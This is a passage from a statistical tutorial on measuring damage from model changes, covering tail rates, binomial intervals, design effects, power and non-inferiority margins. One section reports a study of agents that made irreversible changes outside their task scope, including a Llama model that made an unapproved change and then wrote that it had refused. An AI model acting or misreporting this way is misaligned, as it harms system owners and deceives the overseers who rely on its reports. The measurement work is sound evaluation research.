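The number of separated pairs falls mainly because models drop out. The share of all possible pairs that are separated doubles from 14% to 28%, which supports Wang's case.

The cut-off is a more serious problem because it differs between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a slope of 0.94, fitted to 131 errors with severity of at least 2.5. Its successor, V3.2, has a slope of 0.60, fitted to all 5,548 of its errors. The intervals don't overlap and the error rates are within a point of each other, so by Wang's criterion the slopes separate the two versions. But when Wang fitted both with the same cut-off, the difference in slope was −0.006 (p = 0.87). This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing a model change, and its conclusion depends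 on the cut-off. The relationship between slope and model size also depends on the cut-off, since larger models had heavier tails with the default cut-offs and lighter ones when Wang fixed it at 1.5.

Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both made errors on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12, respectively. Both models made errors of severity 3 or higher on 0.43% of questions, and DeepSeek made fewer errors of severity 2.5 or higher (1.1% of questions, against 1.8% for Ministral), even though its lower slope suggests that its errors are more often catastrophic.

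Comparing tail rates directly separated more pairs of models than comparing slopes did. Among models with similar error rates, Wang found 58 pairs with significantly different rates of errors at severity 3 or above, and 76 pairs at 2.5 or above, after correcting for the number of comparisons. This supports the broader claim that models with similar accuracy can have different rates of severe error, but an evaluator can find these differences without fitting a slope.

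### Setting minimum sample sizes in advance

Software will calculate a 99th percentile from 30 items, even though 30 is too few to estimate it reliably. To avoid reporting such estimates, Moon's study of reasoning effort set minimum sample sizes before collecting the data.

| Summary | Fewest independent items | Items expected in the tail at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 90th and 95th percentiles, maximum | 20 | 1 beyond the 95th percentile |
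| Mean of the worst 10% (CVaR) | 50 | 5 |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 1 |

The study had 30 mathematics problems, so Moon reported the median, 95th percentile and maximum cost per call, but not CVaR or the 99th percentile. Moon had set the rule for which figures to report beforehand, so the results couldn't influence that choice.

These minimums are lenient. Even with 100 independent items, there is a 37% chance that none is beyond the true 99th percentile. The minimums also assume that items are independent, and the 40 in the running example give only about as much information on mean damage as 15 independent items would. By that measure, the example has too few items for even a median or a 90th percentile.

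### What a tail rate leaves out

A tail rate is the share of items with damage above a threshold the analyst fixed in advance. It ignores how far the damage exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 1 nat, for example, an item that loses 1.1 nats counts the same as one that loses 30, and an item that loses 0.9 doesn't count. A model change could therefore make every severe failure much worse without affecting the rate.

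Counting the items above a damage threshold also discards information. If the analyst knew that damage followed an exponential distribution, the mean damage would determine the share of items above any threshold. Estimating that share from the mean would take 41% fewer items than counting if the true share were 10%, and 79% fewer if it were 1%. But this reduction depends on having the right distribution. An exponential distribution with the running example's mean of 0.235 nats would put only 1.4% of items above 1 nat, compared with the 10% observed.

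Estimating the rate requires no such assumption. Each item either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so for independent items the number that exceed it follows a binomial distribution whatever the shape of the tail. An enormous value counts the same as any other value above the threshold, so it can't distort the rate. Bahadur and Savage's theorem doesn't rule out a valid interval for the rate, because the rate is the mean of scores that can only be 0 or 1.

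The rate omits severity, so the analyst can list the worst cases beside it: 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 nats in family F, and 1.2 nats in family G. The list shows whether the change barely crossed the threshold on four answers or badly damaged them. The developer can also read those answers to look for a common cause, which no summary statistic would reveal.

Future damage can exceed the worst case on the list. If the eight families are independent draws from the same population, a ninth is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, ties aside. It therefore has a one in nine chance of having higher mean damage than the worst of the first eight.

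## Estimating the rate of severe damage

In the running example, four of the 40 items lost more than 1 nat, which is a tail rate of 10%. If the items were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 24%. But three of the four are in family F, and allowing for families widens the interval to about 2% to 37%. Even if a test of 40 items in eight families found no severe damage, the true rate could still be 15%.

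### Choosing the threshold

For a threshold t, the tail rate q is the probability that the damage D to a new item exceeds t. The estimate is the share of the n tested items that exceed it:

$$q = P(D > t), \qquad \hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i > t]$$

The indicator **1**[dᵢ > t] is 1 if item i has damage above t and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate can depend heavily on the threshold:

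| Threshold (nats) | Items above it | Tail rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5% |

An analyst who picked the threshold after seeing these results could report a rate anywhere from 2.5% to 50%, so it's important to fix the threshold beforehand, along with one or two alternatives to report. Here, an alternative of 0.5 nats would give the same rate, because no item has damage between 0.3 and 1.2 nats. Only one item would exceed an alternative of 2 nats.

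The best basis for a threshold is a consequence that matters to users. A loss of 1 nat lowers an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.33, so the model will usually give a different answer. The same loss also lowers a probability of 0.003 to 0.001, which hardly matters because the original model almost never gave that answer. An analyst who cares only about losing good answers can consider only the items that the original model got right. If the harm comes from a specific event, such as an agent deleting the wrong records, counting that event is simpler than choosing a threshold in nats.

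If no practical consequence suggests a threshold, the analyst can base it on prediction noise. This means running the unchanged model twice and choosing a value that the differences between runs rarely exceed. Suppose the threshold is the largest absolute difference among 40 independent items. The next item has a 1 in 41 chance of a larger difference, and half of such differences will be in the direction of damage. In a new test of 40 items, noise alone would then put about 0.5 items above the threshold on average. A larger set of reruns or a higher threshold reduces this number. If the reruns match exactly, this method gives a threshold of zero, and the analyst must instead decide how much damage matters.

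### Subtracting the rate in the control

Noise can exceed almost any threshold occasionally, so the analyst should subtract the exceedance rate of the no-change control. If cᵢ is the difference between the control's two runs on item i, the excess rate is

$$\hat q_{\text{excess}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{1}[d_i > t] - \mathbf{1}[c_i > t]\big)$$

If one of the 40 control differences were above 1 nat, the excess rate in the running example would be 10% minus 2.5%, or 7.5 percentage points. Each item contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the sum, so the methods for paired differences in families also apply.

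The control needs different runs from the ones that set the threshold. If the threshold is the largest difference between two runs, the exceedance rate for those runs will be zero however noisy the model is.

### A tail rate for corrected concepts

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, used a much lower threshold, 0.05 nats. They studied models that first predict concepts people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use the concepts to predict a label, such as its species. When a person corrects a wrong concept, the loss on the right label can fall or rise, and they counted how many corrections raised it by more than 0.05 nats. A rise of 0.05 nats reduces the label's probability by about 5% of its value. That is a small change, but it was about 30 times the mean harm in their main comparison on bird photographs. In the running example, the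 same threshold would count half the items as severely damaged.

That comparison was between models trained with and without a penalty on harmful corrections. To make it fair, the researchers rescaled how strongly each model responded to corrections until both had the same mean harm on the data used for fitting. They did this in two ways, and the share of corrections with large harm depended on which one they used:

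| Rescaling | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for all concepts | 0.19% | 0.32% |
| A separate factor for each concept | 0.72% | 0.65% |

With separate factors, the penalty barely changed mean harm on the test images (0.00170 nats without it, 0.00173 with it) but made large harms 10% rarer. With one factor, it made large harms 66% more common. Lai and colleagues treat the tail rate as a secondary measure and don't base a decision rule on it, which seems sensible when a technical choice like this can reverse the result.

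A model can also have a low tail rate because it responds less to everything. When the researchers trained whole models instead of only the response to corrections, the penalty lowered the share of corrections with large harm by 10.6 percentage points. Shrinking the unpenalized models' responses lowered it by 11.4 points, and those models also predicted the labels better. Comparing two patches by their tail rates could mislead a developer in a similar way, since a patch that does almost nothing will rarely do severe damage. Reporting the rate of large improvements as well guards against this. In the running example that rate is zero, because no item improved by more than 0.1 nats.

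### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

If the items are independent, the normal interval for 4 out of 40 is 10% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.7% to 19%. This interval is unreliable for rare events because its standard error is calculated from the estimated rate. If a sample has fewer events than expected, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow.

The *Wilson interval* instead contains every rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. For x items above the threshold and z = 1.96, the limits are

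$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The centre of the interval is the rate the analyst would get after adding about two damaged and two undamaged items to the data. For 4 damaged items out of 40, the interval is 4.0% to 23%.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its limits are the rates p_L and p_U that satisfy

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

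When 4 of 40 items are above the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.8% to 24%. A test of 40 items would have a 2.5% chance of four or more above the threshold if the true rate were 2.8%, and the same chance of four or fewer if it were 24%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* compares these methods in simulations with 10 to 250 independent texts. With fewer than 50 texts and a true proportion near 1, coverage of the normal interval sometimes fell to 0.6 or lower, and the percentile bootstrap was also erratic. The same problem arises near 0, because if 5% of items are damaged, 95% are undamaged. Clopper–Pearson coverage was always at least 0.95. Wilson intervals were narrower, and their coverage was similar but sometimes slightly lower. Wilson is a good default for describing a rate, but Clopper–Pearson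 is better when a release rule depends on the upper limit.

### Damaged items and damaged families

In the running example, two of the eight families (F and G) have at least one item above 1 nat. This family rate of 25% estimates the share of request types that are affected. Its Clopper–Pearson interval is 3% to 65%, which is valid if the families are independent, even though the items within them are not. The interval doesn't apply to the 10% item rate, which estimates how often a request will suffer severe damage.

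The family rate also depends on how many items each family has. If every item had an independent 10% chance of severe damage, 41% of families of five would have at least one damaged item, as would 88% of families of 20. A developer could therefore raise the family rate just by writing more variants, so comparisons between tests need families of the same size.

To get an interval for the item rate that allows for families, the analyst can calculate the design effect for the indicator, which is 1 for the four damaged items and 0 for the other 36. The average is 0.5 damaged items per family. Family F has 3, G has 1 and the rest have none, so the squared deviations from this average are 6.25 for F and 0.25 for each of the other seven, which total 8.0. Treating the items as independent gives a sum of squared deviations of 40 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6. The design effect is 8.0/3.6, or about 2.2, and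 the effective sample size is 40/2.2, or about 18.

This design effect is smaller than the 2.7 for mean damage because the indicator does not measure how severe the damage in F was. Putting n = 18 and x = 1.8 into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 2.6% to 31%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the design effect as known when it comes from only eight families. A further correction shrinks the effective sample size by the squared ratio of the normal multiplier to the t multiplier:

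$$n^{*} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}} \times \left(\frac{1.96}{t_{G-1}}\right)^2$$

With seven degrees of freedom, t is 2.36, so n* is about 12.4 and the interval is 2.1% to 37%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* found that this correction raised coverage from 0.930 to 0.947 for a close variant of the Wilson interval, in simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts.

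| Method | 95% interval for the item rate |
|---|---|
| Normal, 40 independent items | 0.7% to 19% |
| Wilson, 40 independent items | 4.0% to 23% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 40 independent items | 2.8% to 24% |
| t interval on the eight family rates | −8% to 28% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile | 0% to 25% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 18 | 2.6% to 31% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 12.4 | 2.1% to 37% |

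The t interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. The bootstrap interval includes zero because 10% of resamples contain neither F nor G, even though four items above the threshold prove that the true rate isn't zero. The last interval in the table is the most credible, but it depends on a design effect that would have been very different without F in the sample.

### When no item is severely damaged

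If none of the 40 items had exceeded 1 nat, every bootstrap resample would also have had none, and the interval would have run from 0% to 0%. The standard errors would also have been zero, whether or not the analyst accounted for families.

The binomial distribution still gives a useful upper limit. If the true rate is q, the probability that n independent items are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

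$$q_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 40 items the limit is 7.2%, close to the 7.5% given by the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of items. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is higher, at 8.8%.) For eight families the limit is 31%, and the shortcut is less accurate, giving 37.5%.

With 40 clean items in eight families, the upper limit on the item rate lies between 7.2% and 31%, depending on how strongly damage clusters within families. The analyst can't estimate the design effect from a test with no events, because every item has the same outcome. If earlier tests suggest a design effect of 2.2, the effective sample size is 18 and the limit is 15%. Without such evidence, the safe choice is 31%, the limit on the family rate. When families are equally large, the share of items with severe damage can't be higher than the share of families with at least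 one such item, so a limit on the family rate also applies to the item rate.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes another remedy, which is to add one invented group, with one success and one failure, before resampling. This improved coverage in the paper's simulations, especially with few groups. For 40 clean items in eight families, this method gives an upper limit of about 8%, far below the safe limit of 31%. The whole width of the interval comes from the invented family.

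To show that a rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 clean independent items, and to show that it is below 1%, 299. Any severe damage raises the number:

| Severely damaged items | Items needed for a limit below 5% | Items needed for a limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A design effect of 2.2 raises the requirement from 59 items to about 131, or 27 families of five. A developer with no estimate of the design effect needs 59 clean families.

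Li and Li (2026) encountered the zero-event problem in a preregistered test reported in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* They tried to fix errors in how language models decide whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. They used a detector to find signs of an error in the model's internal activations, and when it fired, they altered the activations to steer the model towards the right choice. A control with an alteration of size zero reproduced the original decisions exactly, so there was no noise to subtract.

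In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, none of the 211 decisions that had been right became wrong. The preregistered rule required a bootstrap upper limit of at most 5%. When no right decisions become wrong, the bootstrap limit is always zero, so the model would have passed this condition however few decisions the test included. The exact upper limit is 1.41%, which is also below 5%.

But the detector had fired on only six of the 211 decisions, and the other 205 went through unaltered. With no damage in six decisions, the limit is 39.3%. Both limits are correct, but they apply to different rates. The 1.41% limit is for the whole system, in which the detector leaves most correct decisions alone, and the 39.3% limit is for the correct decisions that the system alters. When Li and Li made the same alteration without the detector, it broke 29 of 176 correct decisions, or 16.5%. At that rate,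 six altered decisions in a row would escape damage about a third of the time. Li and Li acknowledge that requiring a 5% limit on altered decisions would have reversed the favourable verdict on this model.

The choice of denominator affects the estimated rate even when there are many events. In the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention broke 52 correct decisions, which was 20% of all 264 correct decisions but 56% of the 93 it altered. A developer testing a knowledge edit or a narrow patch faces the same choice, because most test items may be unrelated to the change. Adding unrelated items lowers the tail rate without making the change any safer for the requests it affects.

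### Damage that appears only on some runs

An item can also look clean because the damage didn't happen on that run. This matters a great deal for agents but little for the loss on a fixed reference answer, which involves no random sampling. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, usually with eight or 16 runs per task. Software compared the database before and after each run, and the run counted as damaging if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task.

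Checking the database was essential because neither the agent's output nor the benchmark's own success check reliably revealed damage. One task required the agent to wait for approval before changing a system. In 12 of 16 runs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made the change but wrote that it had refused. The success check covered only the parts of the database that the task was meant to affect, so it passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs on this task by three models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation.

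The highest rate of damage for any model on any task was 12 runs out of 16. In the development data, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. For the three held-back models the figure was 57.5%, but it came from only five combinations, fewer than the eight that Khurdi had required in advance.

If each run does damage with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p. For k independent runs, the probabilities multiply:

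$$P(\text{all } k \text{ runs clean}) = (1-p)^k$$

The table applies this formula to four of the rates that Khurdi observed.

| Model | Damaging runs | One clean run | Five clean runs | Runs needed to cut the chance of missing damage below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 12 of 16 | 25% | 0.1% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 of 32 | 63% | 10% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 43% | 18 |
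| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 72% | 47 |

The numbers of runs are uncertain. The exact interval for Opus is 5.3% to 32.8%, so an auditor might need as few as eight runs or as many as 56.

The 80% figure is probably too low. The calculation included a combination only if it did damage at least once in eight runs, and one with a true rate of 5% would do so only 34% of the time. When it did, its measured rate would be at least 12.5%. Khurdi's data include a likely example of this bias. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did damage on the approval task in three of eight runs at first, but in only one of 16 when Khurdi tested it again.

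Using the average rate also overstates how well repeated audits detect damage. If every task had a damage rate of 20%, ten runs of a randomly chosen task would all be clean 11% of the time. If half the tasks had a rate of 2% and half a rate of 38%, the average would still be 20%, but the ten runs would all be clean 41% of the time, because ten runs usually miss damage that occurs at a rate of 2%.

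Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage on some runs and not others, and sampled the models' outputs at a temperature of 0.6, so the study doesn't show how common intermittent damage is in ordinary use. It also doesn't show that damage on every run is rare. None of the five held-back combinations did damage every time, but the upper limit on the share that do is still 45%. The study didn't compare models before and after a change, so it can't separate new damage from old. To measure new damage, a developer has to run the original model as many times as the changed one and subtract the original's damage rate from the changed model's.

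One run per item gives an unbiased estimate of how often a random request leads to severe damage, since an item that fails on 16% of runs contributes 0.16 on average, but it can't identify all the vulnerable items. If the items in the running example were agent tasks, and each vulnerable task failed on 16% of runs, the four cases of severe damage would suggest that about 25 of the 40 tasks were vulnerable. A developer who fixed only those four would leave most of the vulnerable tasks unfixed.

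With several runs per item, the analyst should apply the threshold to each run before averaging. Suppose the quality of the answer to an item falls by 8 points on a 10-point scale in one run out of five and doesn't change in the others. The average fall is 1.6 points, so a 5-point threshold applied to the average would miss the severe fall. Applied to each run, the same threshold gives the item a severe-damage rate of 20%. The analyst can then average these rates over items, still treating whole families as the unit when computing the interval.

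## The size of change an evaluation can detect or rule out

A test like the running example has at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy only if the drop is about 28 points or more. The example also can't show that the change is harmless, because its data are compatible with mean damage of more than half a nat.

### The minimum detectable effect

*Power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a real effect. Larger effects are easier to detect, so an analyst planning a test usually fixes the power at 80% and works out the *minimum detectable effect* (MDE), the smallest true effect that the test would detect that often.

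In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured one below the threshold about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The total is 2.80 standard errors. If the paired differences on N independent items have standard deviation s, then

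$$\text{MDE} = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{2.80\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Grouping multiplies the MDE, like the width of an interval, by the square root of the design effect.

In the running example, the right/wrong damage has a standard deviation of 0.40, which gives an MDE of about 18 points for 40 independent items. The design effect for these scores is 2.5, which raises the MDE to about 28 points. With only eight families, the analyst should also use the t distribution, which raises it further to about 35 points.

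A test can detect changes smaller than its MDE, but less often. With an MDE of 28 points, it would detect a 14-point fall 29% of the time. To detect a 5-point fall with 80% power, a developer would need about 500 independent items, or 250 families of five if the variance and design effect stayed the same.

Miller gives the same formula with separate terms for item variance and prediction noise. In the worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The example uses a variance of 1/9 because of the arithmetic slip mentioned earlier. The correct variance, 1/12, gives 727 questions. In another example, with 198 questions and noisy answers, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the correct variance.

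### Sample sizes for paired comparisons

The same formula gives the number of items needed to detect a chosen difference δ:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Kotawala applied the paired formula to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, every pair of five open models on four benchmarks. The paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired one, and the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75 for the middle half of the comparisons. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's version is also paired.) As a check, Kotawala repeatedly drew N* items from the real results of three pairs. McNemar's test was significant in 80–83% of the draws, as intended.

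An analyst using a sample-size calculator can easily end up with half the items a paired evaluation needs. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. The correct paired sample size is 1,028. An analyst with an unpaired calculator might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30, which works if that answer is the number of items per model for two separate tests, about 1,470. But Kotawala reports that two popular tools, G\*Power and R's pwr package, gave 736, as did the formula in a standard 1988 textbook. That figure allows for the variance of only one model, and multiplying it by 0.70 gives 515. An analyst can quickly check a calculator by working out the unpaired figure by hand, which here is 7.85 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40)/0.05².

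Kotawala also divides the actual number of items by the number needed to detect the observed gap, and calls the result the *resolution ratio*. A comparison with a ratio below 1 is unresolved. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, and these included all seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less but none of the 23 with gaps above 5. A comparison can be significant and still unresolved. The HellaSwag pair with an asymptotic p-value of 0.049 had 10,042 items but needed 20,255, a ratio of about one half.

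Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the ratio contains no information beyond the p-value. It equals (T/2.80)², where T is the observed gap in standard errors. In the running example, it is 0.5 if the items are independent and 0.2 after allowing for families. The ratio is more useful as a rough guide to how large the next test should be.

### A budget for tests of 4-bit models

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, simplified the calculation for quantization. With right/wrong scores, the square of a paired difference is 1 if the answer flipped and 0 if it didn't. The variance is therefore f − δ², where f is the share of answers that flip between right and wrong and δ is the true change in accuracy. It can't exceed f, so

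$$\text{MDE} \le 2.80\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

A developer needs only a cautious guess at the flip rate to find the number of items for a given change in accuracy:

| Flip rate | 0.5 points | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 436 | 157 |
| 10% | 31,360 | 7,840 | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 62,720 | 15,680 | 1,742 | 627 |

A claim about a 1-point change requires roughly 4,000 to 16,000 independent items. For the Llama model with the quantized cache, which flipped on 9% of questions, such a claim would require about 7,100.

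Zhuang and colleagues tried the method on 4-bit copies of four models, with 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, but they had not kept the per-item results, so they couldn't measure the flip rate or run McNemar's test. Both require only a record of whether each answer was right. The largest change was a 3.2-point drop for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. The MDE is 2.8 points if 5% of answers flip and 4.0 points if 10% do, so whether the test had enough power to detect a drop of that size depends on the flip rate, which is unknown. The pilot shows how to do the calculation, but it provides no evidence about which row of the table is realistic.

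Their template for planning a test does include a check on the assumed flip rate. If the upper end of the Wilson interval for the observed flip rate is above the assumed rate, the analyst recalculates the MDE using that upper end. In the running example, 7 of 40 answers (17.5%) flipped, and the upper end is 32%. A developer who had correctly guessed 17.5% would still have to raise the MDE from 19 to 25 points, before any allowance for families.

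### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed

A non-significant result may mean only that the test was too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes a comparison on 198 questions in which a compressed 7-billion-parameter model lost 34 right answers and gained 34. Its measured accuracy didn't change, and McNemar's exact test gave a p-value of 1. Yet a 95% interval for the true change in accuracy would run from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 8.

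After a non-significant result, researchers often compute the test's power by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that this *observed power* is just the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value to a lower power. In the running example, the 12.5-point drop is 1.25 standard errors after allowing for families, so the p-value is 0.21 and the observed power is 24%. The resolution ratio is also observed power on a different scale, with a ratio of 1 corresponding to 80%.

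Of two non-significant results, the one with higher observed power has the smaller p-value, and so provides more evidence *against* the null hypothesis. Some researchers wrongly treat a non-significant result with high observed power as good evidence that there is no effect.

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) compares two medical results with the same p-value of 0.71 and the same observed power of 7%. The 95% interval for the treatment's effect on risk runs from a 61% reduction to a 91% increase in one, and from a 1% reduction to a 1% increase in the other. Only the intervals show that the first result leaves open both a large benefit and a large harm, while the second nearly rules out an important effect.

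Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the MDE as an upper limit on the true effect. In the running example, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 32 points, so a 30-point fall in accuracy is still compatible with the data, even though the test had an 85% chance of detecting a fall of that size and found no significant fall.

These objections don't apply to every calculation of power after a test. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics have been too quick to approve of power analysis before a study and distrust it afterward. An analyst who calculates the power to detect a 5-point loss, because a loss that size would matter to users, learns something about the test that the p-value doesn't show. This can help in planning the next test, but the interval is still a better guide to what the current test has ruled out.

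### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

To show that a change is safe enough, the analyst has to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the change does unacceptable harm, and the data have to reject it. A *non-inferiority test* does this in three steps:

1. Before the test, choose a *margin*, the largest loss that would still be acceptable.
2. Calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit on the damage, allowing for families.
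3. Conclude that the changed model is non-inferior only if the upper limit is below the margin.

An *equivalence test* also requires that the model hasn't improved by more than the margin. The analyst calculates a 90% interval and checks that it lies entirely between minus and plus the margin. This amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level at each end. A 90% interval is enough because the true change can't be beyond the margin in both directions at once, so only one of the two tests can give a false pass. A developer checking for damage usually needs only the non-inferiority test.

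In the running example, suppose the margin for mean damage is 0.5 nats. The result depends on how the analyst calculates the upper limit:

| Method | One-sided 95% upper limit (nats) | Below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 independent items | 0.40 | Yes |
| Clustered standard error × 1.645 | 0.497 | Yes |
| t distribution on eight family means | 0.56 | No |

The t limit is the most credible of the three, so the changed model does not meet the margin. An interval that is too narrow causes false alarms in a test for harm and lets damaged models pass a non-inferiority test. Even the t limit may be too low, because it assumes that the family means are roughly normal. If mean damage really is 0.235 nats and families vary as much as they did here, the developer would need about 22 families for an 80% chance of meeting the margin.

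The results for accuracy are much worse. The upper limit on the loss is 33 points, so no sensible margin would be met.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) tested compressed versions of a family of programming models for equivalence and non-inferiority, using 542 paired tasks and a margin of 3 points. The 4-bit copies of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models were equivalent to the most precise versions tested. The 4-bit copy of the 3-billion-parameter model was non-inferior but not equivalent, because it could have been anywhere from 0.6 points worse to 3.1 points better.

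The 4-bit copy of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) solved about 3 percentage points fewer tasks than the original. The loss wasn't significant after correction for testing several sizes (p = 0.14), but the test didn't show non-inferiority either, so a developer can't claim that compression harmed the model or that it didn't. Patodiya acknowledges choosing the non-inferiority margin after seeing the data. The verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range. After correction for testing four sizes, the non-inferiority p-values for two of the three larger models were 0.051 by one method and 0.041 by another.

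Such inconclusive results are the norm. Singh collected 1,707 paired comparisons between models and their compressed copies, and about 70% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Eleven showed both a significant difference and equivalence, which is possible because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance or released the per-item results a reader would need to run the test.

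The number of items needed depends on the margin m. If the true change is zero, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs

$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,s^2}{m^2}$$

independent items. An equivalence test has to pass at both ends, which raises 0.84 to 1.28 and the number of items by 39%. Singh's planning tables use 0.84 for equivalence, so they give only about 60% power. For MMLU, where a typical compressed copy flipped on 14% of questions, the table gives 2,164 items for a 2-point margin, and the correct figure is about 3,000. If the true change is a 1-point loss, only 1 point of that margin is left, and even the non-inferiority test needs four times as many items.

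### Who should set the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so it should come from whoever is responsible for the consequences, such as the team that runs the product or a customer who depends on it. An analyst can work out how many items are needed to test a given margin but can't decide whether users would accept the loss. The team that compressed the model is a poor choice, because a wide margin makes its work easier to approve. Singh advises developers who have too few items to collect more, report the interval without claiming equivalence, or widen the margin and disclose it. Widening the margin makes sense only if somebody would accept the larger loss.

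When a margin is chosen matters as much as who chooses it. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in tool-calling models, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known, and all five comparisons passed. The paper rightly labels the check exploratory and notes that nobody had established that 7 points was negligible.

Schmidt and colleagues describe how medical researchers facing the same problem often combine clinical judgement with earlier data. One approach is to preserve a fixed share of a known benefit. For example, if the original model beat its predecessor by 8 points, a 4-point margin would preserve half the gain. A developer making a series of changes should compare each new version with a fixed reference version. Otherwise, five updates that each lose 3 points against the previous version could all be within a 3-point margin and leave the model 15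 points worse than the original.

If there is no agreed non-inferiority margin, the analyst can report the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this with a clustered bootstrap. In the running example, the smallest supported margin is 0.56 nats. Readers must still decide by their own standards whether that is acceptable.

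### A safe mean with an unacceptable tail rate

If the developer had set the margin at 0.6 nats, the running example would have passed. But one item in ten lost more than 1 nat, and the true rate of such losses could be as high as 37%.

Limiting the mean damage does little to limit how many items are severely damaged. If no item improves, a mean damage of m allows up to m/t of the items to lose more than t nats. A mean of 0.5 nats could therefore mean that nearly half of all items lose more than 1 nat. To guarantee from the mean alone that fewer than 5% of items lose more than 1 nat, the mean would have to be under 0.05 nats. If some items improve, even that guarantee does not hold, because gains can offset severe losses.

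Accuracy can also hide changes in which items a model gets right. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right.

A developer who cares about severe damage therefore needs a second margin, such as a tail rate of 5%, and should release the model only if it meets both. Running two tests doesn't require a correction here, because a model that is unacceptable on either measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing both. But a good model is also less likely to pass both tests than to pass one, and the tail margin may require more data than the mean margin. Showing that the tail rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent items, even if none of them shows severe damage, and the running example has fewer than that.

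### Why barely significant estimates are too large

When a small test finds significant damage, it probably overestimates the damage. In the running example, the standard error after allowing for families is 10 points, so a measured drop in accuracy must be at least 19.6 points to be significant. If the true drop is 5 points, every significant result is either at least 3.9 times too large or has the wrong sign. The table uses the normal approximation to show the average results of tests with this standard error.

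| True drop (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (points) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 24 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 17% | 25 | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 52% | 28 | 1.4 times |
| 28 | 80% | 32 | 1.1 times |

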